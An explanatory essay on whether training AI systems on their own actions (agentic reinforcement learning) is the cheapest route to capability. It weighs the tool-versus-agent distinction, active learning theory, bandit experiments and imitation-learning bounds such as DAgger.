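# Is agentic training the cheapest route to AI capability?

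## What does the argument claim, and what does "cheapest" mean?

Agentic training means training an AI system on its own actions and their results. The developer gives the system a task, such as repairing a faulty program, lets it try, scores what it did and adjusts it to make high-scoring actions more likely. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learned mostly by predicting text that people had already written. Some researchers argue that this older method cannot keep up, and that a system that only answers questions will lose to one that acts, because acting, exploring and correcting mistakes produce training data that no amount of existing text can provide.

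The argument matters for a proposal to make AI safe by building systems that only advise and leaving every action to people. If acting is the cheapest way for AI to learn, developers who follow this proposal face a safety tax, meaning the extra cost or lost performance of a safer design, while rivals who ignore the proposal do not.

### Tools and agents

Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, gave the distinction its best-known form in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* in 2012. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. The program does not drive the car, and a user who dislikes the route can change the settings, pick another or ignore the screen.

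Karnofsky described tool AI and agent AI as two-step instructions with the same first step, which is to calculate which action A would maximise some parameter P, given an existing data set D. In the second step, a tool summarises the calculation for a person, including the likely outcomes and the alternatives, whereas an agent executes A. Karnofsky argued that a programmer can choose the tool version wherever the calculating can be separated from the executing, and he thought that practically all software of the time allowed this. A tool AI gives information or proposals and leaves every action in the world to a person, while an agent AI chooses and carries out actions itself, observes the results and continues.

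The part of this scheme that matters most for training is the data set, D, which Karnofsky's tool takes as fixed. If more data would help, the tool can output what to collect and why, and people decide whether to collect it. Karnofsky did allow the tool a few pre-approved actions, such as querying a Google service, and more freedom once trials had shown which human checks were unnecessary. Those who expect agents to outperform tools think the fixed D is what limits the tool.

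### How a language model learns

A language model takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next token. A token is a word or part of a word. The model's weights, which are billions of numbers, determine those probabilities. Training a model means changing its weights.

The first and broadest stage is pretraining. The model goes through a huge body of text and learns to predict each token from the ones before it. For a text of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$, training lowers the quantity

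$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

which is small when the model gave high probability to the tokens that really came next. Every token brings its own correction, since the right answer is sitting in the text. The model as pretraining leaves it is the base model. Developers then usually apply supervised fine-tuning (SFT), more training of the same sort on chosen examples: good answers to questions, say, or a log of the commands with which an engineer fixed a fault. Pretraining and SFT are both passive training, because the learner had no influence on what the data contain. So, in its usual form, is distillation, where one model learns from the outputs or the token probabilities of another.

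Reinforcement learning (RL) works differently. Nobody shows the program what to do, as NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025) puts it in an account of a lecture by the RL pioneer Richard Sutton; the program has a reward to pursue and must find out by trying which actions earn it. One complete attempt at a task is a rollout. If $\tau$ stands for a rollout, $R(\tau)$ for its score and $\pi_\theta$ for the model with weights $\theta$, training raises the expected score

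$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}[R(\tau)].$$

The subscript matters because it means the rollouts come from the model itself, so when the weights change, the data change too. Training on the current model's own attempts is called on-policy, and training on attempts or texts from any other source, including an older version of the same model, is called off-policy. The attempts take place in an environment, which consists of a software world, its tasks, and the program or rubric that grades the attempts. For a coding agent, that might be a copy of a code repository, a bug report and a set of tests.

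The pass rate is the share of single attempts that succeed, and pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For a single problem with pass rate p and independent attempts, pass@k equals $1-(1-p)^k$. Developers pretrain first because RL needs some successful attempts to reinforce. A model that solves a problem one time in ten has about a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten tries. If the model solves it only one time in a million, it will need about a million attempts, on average, to reach its first success, and every attempt before that scores zero, so RL has no basis for favoring one over another.

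### Why acting might help learning

The slogan for the case against tools comes from *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern. Gwern's commercial reason is that customers want the job done and a person in the loop slows it down. Gwern thinks a second reason, about learning, matters more. An algorithm that can learn which actions to take can also learn which data to study, how long to compute on each question, what to look up and what new data to gather.

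The argument relies on the unequal value of data. A model already predicts most examples well, so another thousand of them teach it little, while one example from a region it has never seen may teach it a lot. Records of human experts don't cover such regions, because experts avoid the stupidest mistakes. Gwern gives the example of programs for the board game Go that are trained only on human games. They can go badly wrong against certain hopeless strategies, because no competent person plays those strategies and so the records don't include the right replies. Collecting data at random doesn't fill the gap either. Random robot-arm movements would include hardly any successful grips, whereas an agent can test its best movement so far, vary it and test again.

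Gwern uses "action" very broadly, though. The essay counts attention mechanisms, which let a network weight some parts of its input more than others. It also counts setting a learning rate automatically and choosing examples from an existing pool, known as active learning. None of these makes a system an agent in Karnofsky's sense. Today's language models all rely on attention, and one that only answers questions is still a tool. Much of Gwern's evidence therefore supports the weaker thesis that it helps to let the learner make choices within the learning process. The evidence that bears on the distinction between tools and agents comes from systems that act on something outside themselves. For example, AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, first learned from human games and then passed the best human players by playing against itself.

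David Silver led the AlphaGo project, and Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award for work on RL. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that in mathematics, coding and science, developers have used up most of the human data that could still improve a strong system, or soon will. Human data also doesn't contain new theorems or technologies. They propose using data that improves as the learner does, which they think can come only from the learner's own interaction with an environment, because a strong enough model will outgrow any fixed method of generating artificial data. Their example is AlphaProof, a theorem-proving system that began with about a hundred thousand human proofs and generated a hundred million more.

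Silver and Sutton also want the score to come from an action's consequences. For example, the score for a cake recipe would come from the person who ate the cake. If an expert instead judges a proposed action before anyone has tried it, the system can never find a strategy that the expert underrates.

This argument is about the limits of human data and only indirectly about cost. If useful human data are running out, the next batch will cost more than the last, but experience might cost even more.

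### Does today's reinforcement learning count as experience?

In their joint paper, Silver and Sutton treat RL on language models as an early case of the kind of learning they describe. They define RL broadly enough to include a system that adapts within a conversation without changing its weights. Sutton took a stricter view in *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. When Patel asked why RL on top of language models was not the way forward, Sutton replied that mathematics is a special case, closer to ordinary planning, whereas the consequences of acting in the empirical world "have to be learned".

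Sutton's statements from 2026 do not all support the same conclusion. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interview with Sutton and the co-founder of his new company, the interviewer suggested that chatbots do some learning within a conversation. Sutton answered, "Their weights never change." Javed accepted pretraining and the training that follows it, but objected that learning stops once people start using the model. He granted that the coding tool Cursor updates some of its models from users' data, though in a way he considers inefficient. At MIT in May, according to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026), Sutton again insisted on learning during deployment. Yet in a speech covered the following month in The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, he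 listed Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with AlphaGo and AlphaProof as systems capable of "true creativity and true discovery". He said that these systems, unlike a plain text generator, have a way to evaluate which of their novel outputs are good.

The statements are consistent if Sutton applies one standard to discovery and another to experiential learning. He requires evaluation for discovery, and a language model trained on tests that its code must pass meets that standard. Most commercial models don't meet his standard for experiential learning in the full sense, because their weights don't keep changing during use.

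Only the standard of evaluation relates to anything developers can buy now. The Tech reports that Sutton told the MIT audience he had no large-scale example of his own design to show because reliable continual learning does not exist yet. His company, Oak Lab, hopes eventually to run a trillion-parameter agent on 20 watts. That would be cheap to run, but it depends on algorithms that have not been developed. Sutton calls present algorithms "weak and inefficient" in a post quoted in BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*. His views therefore give little support to the claim that RL as companies practise it in 2026 is cheap.

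### The argument in steps

Put together and turned into a claim about cost, the argument looks like this:

1. What a model can do depends on the data it learns from, and some data teach far more than others.
2. People have already supplied most of the data that would still improve a strong model.
3. A system that acts can produce data that a passive learner cannot get, namely the results of its own attempts, and these stay informative as it improves.
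4. Beyond some level of capability, a given improvement costs less through such data than through more passive training.
5. No half-measure, such as RL on written reasoning alone or copying the records of someone else's agent, secures the same improvement for less.

Therefore, beyond that level, agentic training is the cheapest route, and a developer who refuses it pays more or gets less.

Gwern argues for premises 1 and 3, and Silver and Sutton argue for premises 2 and 3. The conclusion about cost depends on premises 4 and 5, which are matters of measurement.

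Gwern does offer what looks like a shortcut, a "trivial proof" that agents can always match or beat tools. An agent is free to do nothing except communicate. Where actions are useless it can behave as a tool, and where they help it can do better. In symbols, let $\mathcal{T}$ be the set of behaviours open to a tool, $\mathcal{A}$ the larger set open to an agent, and $V(b)$ how well behaviour $b$ performs. Since $\mathcal{T}$ lies inside $\mathcal{A}$,

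$$\max_{b \in \mathcal{A}} V(b) \ \geq\ \max_{b \in \mathcal{T}} V(b).$$

This is correct, but it compares only the best behaviour in each set and leaves out what a developer spends to find it. A larger set can have a better best member and still be more expensive to search. Premise 4 requires $C_{\text{agent}}(v)$ to be smaller than $C_{\text{tool}}(v)$ at the levels of $v$ that developers care about, where $C_R(v)$ is the least total cost of reaching performance $v$ by route $R$. The inequality above settles this only for levels that no tool can reach at any price, and it does not show whether such levels exist. Gwern acknowledges that a reader may accept the proof and still believe that the best tool and the best agent are equally intelligent.

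The proof also requires that the agent have enough data to learn when to stop acting, and a long enough future to benefit from its exploration. Elsewhere in the essay, Gwern calls RL "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch", though he thinks it is the least bad way to learn to control something complex. He also concedes that building choices into every level of a system makes it harder to implement, may raise or lower the amount of data it needs, and can greatly increase the computing needed for training. In return, Gwern promises better asymptotic performance, meaning performance in the limit of ample data and computing. Developers work to a budget and may be far from that limit.

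Gwern also says that agents can get better results with less computation and less data, which seems to contradict all this. The difference is partly whether one counts the computation used in training or in use. A network that has learned to stop early on easy questions saves computation every time someone uses it, but teaching it when to stop took computation first.

The same proof is useful to developers of tools, because if an agent can behave as a tool, they can train an agent and release it with its actions switched off. The argument about cost concerns how a system is trained, which is a separate decision from what it is allowed to do afterwards. This leaves open whether an agent restricted in this way is as safe as a system that never learned to act.

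### Which costs?

People usually take "cheapest" to mean using the least compute for training. In passive training, the text already exists and the model learns from every token. In RL, the model must first generate a rollout token by token, and may then receive only a single numerical reward for the whole rollout.

Human-made data have their own price, which is close to nothing for a public web page and an expert's hourly wage for a specially written demonstration. The data scarcity that Silver and Sutton describe would raise this price.

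People also have to build the environments and the graders. When the interviewer on Sequoia Capital's podcast mentioned self-driving cars that had learned mostly in simulation, Javed asked how many engineers it had taken to make the simulator. He was arguing for learning directly from the world instead of from simulators, but his point applies equally to the artificial repositories and mock websites in which developers train agents today. "Data from experience" can therefore involve high labour costs.

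Elapsed time is easy to overlook, but spending more money only partly reduces it. A rollout that includes a test suite takes at least as long as the tests do. Silver and Sutton imagine a health agent whose reward depends on a user's sleep and heart rate over months. A developer can run many such agents in parallel, but the data for each reward still takes months to collect.

The final cost is the computing a model does each time it is used. Nathan Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes inference-time scaling, in which a model improves its answers by computing more when it responds, through longer reasoning or several samples. Two models may therefore score the same on a benchmark even though one costs many times more per answer, so comparing only their training costs would be misleading.

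A method can use little of one of these resources and a lot of another. Agentic training may well need less human-made data but more computing and engineers' time. "Cheapest" therefore has to mean the lowest total cost of reaching a stated level of capability from a stated starting point. Starting from random weights, agentic training on any complex task is about the most expensive method there is, as the one-in-a-million pass rate illustrates. The serious version of the claim is that once somebody has paid for a base model, agentic training is the cheapest way to make it more capable.

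### Three kinds of training

RL on language models comes in two forms, so the choice at that stage is wider than "passive or agentic". Reasoning RL rewards a model for solutions it writes itself, typically to problems whose answers a program can check, and the model doesn't act on anything outside itself. Agentic RL rewards sequences of actions in an environment that responds to them.

| | Passive training | Reasoning RL | Agentic RL |
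|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the data | People, or another model | The model's own solutions | The model's own actions and their results |
| What comes back during an attempt | No attempt takes place | Nothing but the model's own text | Error messages, test results, file contents, web pages |
| Source of the correction | The next token in the text | A check of the answer | Tests or a rubric applied to the outcome |
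| What the developer must obtain | Texts and demonstrations | Problems with checkable answers | Working environments with tasks and graders |

Reasoning models were the first major success of RL with checkable rewards on language models, at the end of 2024. They partly support the claim that experience beats imitation, though people often cite them as proof of it. They learn from their own attempts, at the edge of their own ability, and to that extent their success supports premise 3. But the only outside information they receive is whether an attempt succeeded. The consequences of a step in algebra follow from rules that the model can already know, as Sutton argued to Patel. A coding agent, by contrast, can run a program and discover that a library no longer behaves as its manual describes, which it could not have worked out by reasoning alone.

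The cost of reasoning RL does not carry over to agentic RL either. In IBM's *Pioneering reinforcement learning researcher contemplates AI's future*, the researcher Riemer explains that mathematics suits RL because it is easy to construct a reward from whether the answer was right. A task with many steps on live software needs a working copy of that software for every attempt, and often a more complex way to judge the result. Agentic RL may therefore be expensive even if reasoning RL turns out to be cheap.

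Reasoning RL produces a model that answers questions, so a developer who builds only tools can use the method without giving anything up. Each gain from reasoning RL therefore counts in favour of learning by trial and error but against premise 5, because the tool builder can have that gain too.

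## Can a learner that chooses its own data learn from less?

The theory of active learning makes precise Gwern's claim that some data are far more informative than others. An active learner has a large supply of unlabelled examples and chooses which to have labelled, while a passive learner gets labels for examples drawn at random. For a few simple problems, theorists have worked out how many labels each needs.

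### Finding a threshold

Suppose a component works at every temperature up to some limit and fails above it, and the learner has to find the limit. Temperatures are scaled from 0 to 1, all equally likely to come up in use, and the learner may predict wrongly for at most a share ε of them.

A passive learner gets the results of n tests at random temperatures. The component's limit lies between the hottest test it survived and the coolest one it failed, and the other results add no information. Random temperatures leave gaps about 1/n wide, so the learner needs roughly 1/ε tests to locate the limit to within ε.

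An active learner tests at 0.5 first. If the component survives, the limit must be higher, so the next test is at 0.75, and if it fails there, the one after is at 0.625. Each result halves the interval that can contain the limit. After k tests the interval is $2^{-k}$ wide, which means the learner needs about

$$k \approx \log_2 \frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

tests. For ε = 0.001, random testing takes about 1,000 labels and chosen testing takes 10, since $2^{10}$ is 1,024. For an error of one in a million, the figures are a million and 20.

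This example comes from Settles's *Active Learning Literature Survey* (2010), which is also Gwern's source for the two rates. Settles calls it a toy problem and assumes that unlabelled points cost nothing. The survey reports a much smaller gain on a real task, telling posts about baseball from posts about hockey. A program that always selected the post it was least certain about for labelling was right 81% of the time after 30 labels, compared with 73% for a version trained on 30 random posts.

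### Adaptive experiments

The same idea applies to experiments that compare several options. Statisticians call this a bandit problem, after a row of slot machines with unknown odds. A fixed trial tests every option the same number of times, while a bandit algorithm uses the results as they come in to drop options that are clearly doing worse.

How much an adaptive trial saves depends on how much worse the weaker treatments are. The number of tests needed to tell apart two success rates that differ by Δ is proportional to $1/\Delta^2$. Suppose the best of ten treatments works 60% of the time, the runner-up 50%, and the other eight 20%. A fixed trial has to separate the top two, so it needs about $1/0.1^2 = 100$ tests of each treatment, or 1,000 in all. An adaptive trial can drop each of the eight weak treatments after about $1/0.4^2 \approx 6$ tests and spend 200 on the top two, or about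 250 in all. (Both totals need multiplying by a constant that depends on how certain the experimenter wants to be.) If the other nine treatments all worked 50% of the time, the adaptive trial would save almost nothing. This is the worst case, which is why *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Lee and colleagues, 2021) describes passive and active collection as similarly effective for bandits.

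An experimenter can also run more tests where the results vary most. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* cites gains of 50% or more over splitting the tests evenly. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) applies the same principle to choosing which test questions people should label to estimate a language model's accuracy, and reports needing 22.9% fewer labels on average.

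In laboratory science the savings can be larger, but they depend heavily on what they are measured against. Settles describes a "robot scientist" that chose and ran its own experiments on yeast genes. It spent a hundredth of what randomly generated experiments would have cost, and a third of what always running the cheapest available experiment would have cost.

### Rare successes

The case for learning by acting is much stronger for Gwern's robot arm, which has to make many choices in a row before it gets any reward, than for a bandit algorithm, which makes one choice and gets the result.

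Suppose a lock has ten dials, each with four settings. The dials turn in order, and the lock jams at the first wrong setting. There are $4^{10}$, or about a million, combinations, so a data set of random attempts would contain about one success per million. The last dial is the hardest to learn, because an attempt reveals something about it only if the first nine are right. An agent that can choose its attempts finds the first setting in at most four tries, then repeats that setting while it works on the second dial, and so on. It opens the lock in at most 40 tries.

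Xiao and colleagues proved a general version of this. In a task with S possible situations, A actions in each and H steps per attempt, suppose that people fix the rule for collecting data in advance. Then, even if they pick the best such rule, the number of attempts needed to find a nearly optimal strategy can grow as fast as

$$\frac{A^{\min(S-1,\,H)}}{\varepsilon^2},$$

where ε is now the permitted shortfall from the best possible score. Collectors who adapt to what they have seen need only a number that grows polynomially, meaning as some fixed power of S, A and H. If either S or H is small, passive collection remains affordable. If both are large, it is hopeless.

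Acting helps little, however, if the agent explores blindly. In the lock example, the agent could tell after each dial whether it had gone wrong. If the lock gave no sign until the tenth dial, the agent would be guessing at random among a million combinations, and its only advantage over random data would be that it could repeat the right combination once it found it. Gwern makes this point about the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where rewards are so rare that an agent exploring by occasional random moves "might as well not be an agent". Better methods steer the agent towards situations it has rarely encountered.

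The theorem also concerns data from people who don't yet know the solution, and most human text isn't like that. A manual for the lock would give the combination. Xiao and colleagues note that when passive RL does well on benchmarks, the data almost always come from a slightly noisy version of a near-optimal strategy. They regard this as unrealistic for fields such as healthcare, but a language model trained on the work of competent programmers is in roughly that position. For such a model the trouble starts where human competence ends. Xiao and colleagues showed that a two-stage scheme, which collects data with a strategy already close to the best, doesn't escape the exponential bound in the worst case either. This supports Silver and Sutton's argument about going beyond human data more than it supports the idea that agents learn known skills cheaply. (Copying experts has a separate weakness,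 which is that a copier's small errors can build up and take it into situations the experts never recorded.)

### What observation cannot settle

In all these examples, a passive learner would reach the same result with enough data. But passive data may never be enough to answer questions about cause and effect.

Take a web server whose log shows, for every hour, whether its memory cache was full and whether its responses were slow. Each happens half the time, and 90% of the time they happen or fail to happen together. Perhaps the full cache slows the server down. Or perhaps slow responses make requests pile up, and these fill the cache. Both explanations predict exactly the same log:

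| | A full cache causes slowness | Slowness fills the cache |
|---|---|---|
| Hours with a full cache and slow responses | 45% | 45% |
| Hours with a full cache and fast responses | 5% | 5% |
| Hours with an empty cache and slow responses | 5% | 5% |
| Hours with an empty cache and fast responses | 45% | 45% |
| Slow hours if an engineer keeps the cache empty | 10% | 50% |

A passive learner sees only the first four rows, and a log of a billion hours would make those figures more precise without favouring either explanation. The last row differs because the engineer has overridden whatever normally fills the cache. In twenty hours of this, the server would be slow for about two hours if the cache was the cause, and for about ten, as often as before, if it was only a symptom. That difference is usually enough to decide between the explanations.

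A learner can sometimes find the answer without an intervention. A log with finer timestamps might show which change came first, and someone who knows how the server works may not need the log at all. A learner can also use other people's interventions. If an engineer emptied the cache, saw the server speed up and wrote about it on a forum, a language model can learn the answer by predicting that post. Text contains many such reports, so pretraining is less passive in this sense than learning from the server log. But pretraining can't supply the result of an intervention that nobody has tried, such as running a program someone has just written.

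### When the saving disappears

The binary search in the threshold example relies on a limit existing and on every label being correct. If the label at 0.5 is wrong, the learner discards the half that contains the limit.

*Exponential Savings in Agnostic Active Learning through Abstention* (Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy, 2021) summarises what the theorist Kääriäinen established about these two conditions in 2006. If each label is wrong with a fixed probability below one half, and the learner's set of possible rules includes the best one, the learner can ask again and keep the logarithmic saving. The difficulty comes from labels that are close to a coin toss. In a problem with a single input, whose label is 1 with probability either 0.51 or 0.49, the learner must find out which probability is correct and has only one question to ask. This takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ labels, or 10,000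 for ε = 0.01, and an active learner needs as many as a passive one.

The saving in labels can also vanish when the labels are perfect but no available rule fits them. Suppose the learner has only two rules, which disagree about every input, and the first is right on 51% of inputs, scattered without any pattern. Choosing inputs cleverly can't reveal the better rule, so the learner has to sample and count, which again takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ labels. Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy quote Kääriäinen's conclusion that "exponential savings should not be expected in realistic models of active learning". Their remedy is to let the learner decline to predict on some inputs, for a penalty slightly below the average penalty for guessing. For thresholds, this restores a nearly logarithmic rate whatever the noise.

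Without that option, something survives, but it is modest. Let η be the error rate of the best rule the learner could possibly choose, and d a measure of how rich its set of rules is. Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2008), in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, proved that an active learner may need on the order of

$$\frac{d\,\eta^2}{\varepsilon^2} \quad\text{labels, where the matching figure for a passive learner is}\quad \frac{d\,\eta}{\varepsilon^2},$$

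to get within ε of that best rule. The ratio between the two is η. If the best rule is wrong 10% of the time, choosing data can cut the labels to about a tenth, and if it is wrong 25% of the time, to about a quarter. Hanneke (2025), in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning*, completed the picture by showing that a suitable algorithm achieves a saving proportional to η for every set of rules, at least in the term that dominates when ε is small. So choosing data always helps in theory, and on noisy problems it helps by a constant factor.

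Experimental results are consistent with the smaller estimate. In five tests on standard data sets, Beygelzimer and colleagues' program used 40% to 82% of the labels and ended with error rates close to those of passive learning, clearly better in one case and slightly worse in another. Settles also lists studies in which active learning needed more labels than random sampling, and warns that successes may be overrepresented in published work. Examples chosen to suit one model's uncertainties may also be less useful if they are reused to train its successor.

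These theorems all concern sorting inputs into two classes, so they apply to language models only by analogy. Predicting text resembles the noisy case, because several next words are often equally reasonable. Running a program is closer to the threshold problem, because the same program on the same input usually gives the same result. If the analogy holds, choosing one's own data should help more with coding than with general conversation.

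### Labels and computation

*Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) follows the usual convention and measures active learning by the number of labels the learner requests. This makes sense when each label takes an hour of a biologist's time, but it leaves out the computing needed to decide what to ask, which can be large. Settles observes that most of the favourable theorems up to 2010 relied on algorithms too complex to run in practice. In *A Competitive Algorithm for Agnostic Active Learning*, Price and Zhou (2023) found a method that stays within a known factor of the fewest labels possible for any problem of this kind. They also proved that reducing the factor further is NP-hard, which means that an efficient algorithm for doing so is unlikely to exist.

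When labels are cheap, buying all of them can be better than choosing which examples to label. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) compares ways of training small models to detect hate speech in TikTok comments. None of the four strategies for choosing which comments to label reliably beat random sampling. Having a language model label 25,000 comments for $29 did help. One detector trained on those labels scored 0.771 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.726 for the same detector trained on $316 worth of human labels.

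*Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) found a similar result when training a language model to prefer the better of two answers it had just written. Selecting the most informative questions and pairs of answers gave little or no benefit over picking them at random. The paper attributes this partly to the variety in the model's answers and partly to how much the model already knew from pretraining. It tested only one selection strategy, on models of up to 7 billion parameters, so larger models might behave differently. The result is evidence against careful selection, but it doesn't show whether learning from one's own attempts helps, because the model trained on its own answers in both conditions.

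Pretraining is the extreme case of easily obtained labels, because the text itself supplies them. A developer with trillions of tokens has trillions of labels, so a theorem about learning from fewer labels is of little use. The scarce resource is the computing needed to train on each token. It takes a separate calculation to determine whether a model learns more per unit of computing from an agent's attempts than from text.

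### Choosing without acting

The active learner in the threshold example is a tool by Karnofsky's definition. It names a temperature, and a person runs the test.

Language models can already learn from less data by choosing it themselves. *Active Learning for Interatomic Potentials* (2026), a review, describes work by Wang and colleagues in which a language model with fixed weights proposed experimental conditions. Software matched each proposal to the most similar material in a list, and the measured result was added to the model's prompt. In most settings, the model found the best material after testing under 30% of the list. The review reports this as a saving of over 70% compared with testing everything. The advantage over chance is smaller, because testing in random order would find the best material halfway through the list on average. One of the four data sets was new and could not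 have been in the model's training text, which suggests that the model was not just remembering answers.

Putting a person between the question and the answer adds time to every round. For ten temperature tests or a few dozen materials, the added time is small compared with the time the experiments take. For a program that needs thousands of quick trials, each depending on the last, the person would be by far the slowest and most expensive part. A developer who avoids agents for safety therefore loses little of the benefit of choosing data when experiments are slow and expensive, but could lose a lot of it in software.

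A passive learner, which takes no actions and requests no data, can also benefit if people or a filter select its training text. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), by researchers at Apple, ranks web documents by their similarity to examples from standard tests and keeps the top of the ranking. Models trained on the selected text needed about a fifth of the computing to match the accuracy of models trained on unfiltered text, and a little under half to match models trained on text from a strong existing filter. Some of this gain comes from selecting text for the same tests used to measure success, but the method still matched or beat existing filters when the researchers targeted a different set of tests.

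How much text can be left out depends on how much computing is available, however. The Apple researchers estimated that the best share of text to keep rises from 3% for small training runs to 30% for runs with a thousand times more computing. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) asked which data set is best if computing is no constraint. They applied five filters, which kept between 2% and 50% of the text, to a 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages. Small models did better on filtered text, but models with at least 330 million parameters did best on the whole sample after enough passes through the data. Adding documents with their words randomly shuffled eventually helped too, presumably because words that belong together still appeared together.

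Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on the full archive of 240 trillion tokens would start to outperform training on a standard filtered version at about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations. That is roughly 2,000 times their figure for the largest current pretraining runs, so they expect filters to remain useful while computing is scarce. For passive training, then, how much the unequal value of data matters depends largely on how much computing a developer can devote to the less useful parts. Filtering takes few resources because it only chooses among existing documents, which also means it can't provide the result of an experiment that nobody has run.

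## Does training on one's own mistakes work better than watching an expert?

Records of human Go games lack replies to moves that no competent person plays, a gap that Gwern pointed out and that filtering can't fill. Such gaps do more harm in a task with many steps, because the learner's own mistakes lead into them. Suppose a model learns to repair software from the logs of skilled engineers and then edits the wrong file. No engineer in the logs did that, so the model has to act in a situation unlike anything in its training data, and its next command is more likely to be wrong too. Researchers call this compounding error. *On-Policy Distillation*, a guide from the AI company Thinking Machines, compares learning from an expert's records to watching a grandmaster play chess, where the moves are excellent but a novice will rarely reach the positions in which the grandmaster makes them.

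### How fast errors build up

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. They considered a task with T steps in which the learner, when in situations an expert would reach, departs from the expert's choice with probability ε at each step. Each wrong step adds at most 1 to the total loss.

Until its first slip, the learner is in situations that the expert would also have reached, so the probability that the first slip comes at any particular step is at most ε. After the slip, nothing guarantees what the learner will do. In the worst case it gets every remaining step wrong, at a cost of at most T. The slip can come at any of the T steps, so the expected extra cost is at most

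$$\underbrace{T}_{\text{places to slip}} \times \underbrace{\varepsilon}_{\text{chance of slipping there}} \times \underbrace{T}_{\text{cost from then on}} = T^2\varepsilon.$$

A learner that always got back on track at once would make only about Tε mistakes. With an error rate of 1% per step, the two cases compare like this:

| Length of task | Chance of at least one slip | Expected mistakes if the learner recovers at once | Expected mistakes if it never recovers |
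|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 10% | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 100 steps | 63% | 1 | 37 |

The learner that never recovers makes roughly seventy times as many mistakes on a task ten times as long. The increase would be a hundredfold if the number of steps didn't limit the number of mistakes. The second column matters for tasks that a single error ruins. On those tasks, even a learner that is good at recovering fails the 100-step run 63% of the time, and only a lower error rate helps.

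### Letting the learner make the mistakes

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The learner first trains on the expert's demonstrations. Then it attempts the task, and the expert records the right action for every situation the learner reaches. The developer adds these answers to the existing data, retrains the learner on all of it and repeats the process. After a few rounds, the data cover the situations that the learner's own mistakes lead to.

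To see why this makes the growth linear, imagine a run in which the learner takes the first few steps and the expert takes the rest. Giving the learner one more step does harm only if it gets that step wrong, which happens with probability ε. The harm is then at most u, the most that one wrong action can do when an expert acts from there on. Going from a run controlled entirely by the expert to one controlled entirely by the learner takes T such changes, so the total expected harm is at most $uT\varepsilon$. If u is 3 and the error rate is again 1%, this is 0.3 for 10 steps and 3 for 100.

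The guarantee depends on whether the expert can recover from the learner's mistakes. If the learner deletes the only copy of a database, no expert can restore it, so u may be as large as T, which makes the bound quadratic again. The error rate is also now measured on the situations the learner encounters, which are more varied than the expert's, so 1% may be harder to achieve.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games. In a kart race on a track floating in space, a program that copied a human driver kept falling off. Training it on more of the human's laps didn't help, because the laps were nearly all alike. With DAgger, the program stopped falling off after 15 rounds of one lap each. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the program that copied an expert often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching them, so its recorded play had no examples of jumping from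 right beside one. The program trained with DAgger also got stuck in the early rounds, but it learned to get free because the expert labeled those situations with the moves it would make.

The gain was much smaller in a third test, reading handwritten words letter by letter, where a mistake at worst gives a misleading hint about the next letter. DAgger got 85.5% of letters right, compared with 83.6% for ordinary copying.

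DAgger lies between passive and agentic training. The learner's actions determine which situations enter the data, but the expert supplies all the answers, so the method trains the learner to match the expert and gives it no way to discover anything better. DAgger is therefore evidence that a system's own attempts produce useful data, but not that they take a system beyond human knowledge.

### When copying is enough

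Foster, Block and Misra's *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) found that long tasks are less of a problem for imitation than Ross and Bagnell's quadratic bound suggests. Ross and Bagnell took the learner's error rate as given, while Foster and colleagues asked how many demonstrations the learner needs. A learner that uses the same weights at every step can learn from every decision in a demonstration, and demonstrations of longer tasks contain more decisions. Foster and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the chance of departing from the expert anywhere in a run depends on the number of demonstrations and not on the length of the task.

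Suppose that chance is 10%. Even if every departure ruins the rest of the run, the learner can expect at most one mistake in 10 steps and ten mistakes in 100, which is linear growth without any DAgger. In general, the copier's shortfall in total reward is at most proportional to

$$\frac{R\,\log|\Pi|}{n},$$

where n is the number of demonstrations, |Π| the number of rules the learner could end up with, and R the highest total reward that a run can earn. If a run earns a single reward for success at the end, R is 1, and long tasks need no more demonstrations than short ones. If every step earns a reward, R equals T, and the shortfall grows in proportion to length. Foster and colleagues also showed that without further assumptions, no method that consults the expert during learning can improve on this across the board.

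The proof requires the learner to train on the logarithmic loss, the same quantity that pretraining lowers, instead of on a count of wrong actions. It also requires that one set of weights makes the decisions at every step, that the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, and that the expert's rule for choosing actions is among those available to the learner.

Language models meet the requirements about the loss and the weights by design. They often fail the last requirement, for example when a small model copies a large one that it lacks the capacity to reproduce. The learners in Ross and colleagues' video games very probably failed it too. They were simple linear models that received only image features, while the expert in *Super Mario Bros.* was a planner with access to the game's internal state. Copying may have done so badly there partly because the learners could never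 have matched the expert. Separately, if the expert varies its actions and every step earns a reward, the number of demonstrations may again have to grow with the square of the task's length, and consulting the expert during learning doesn't generally avoid this.

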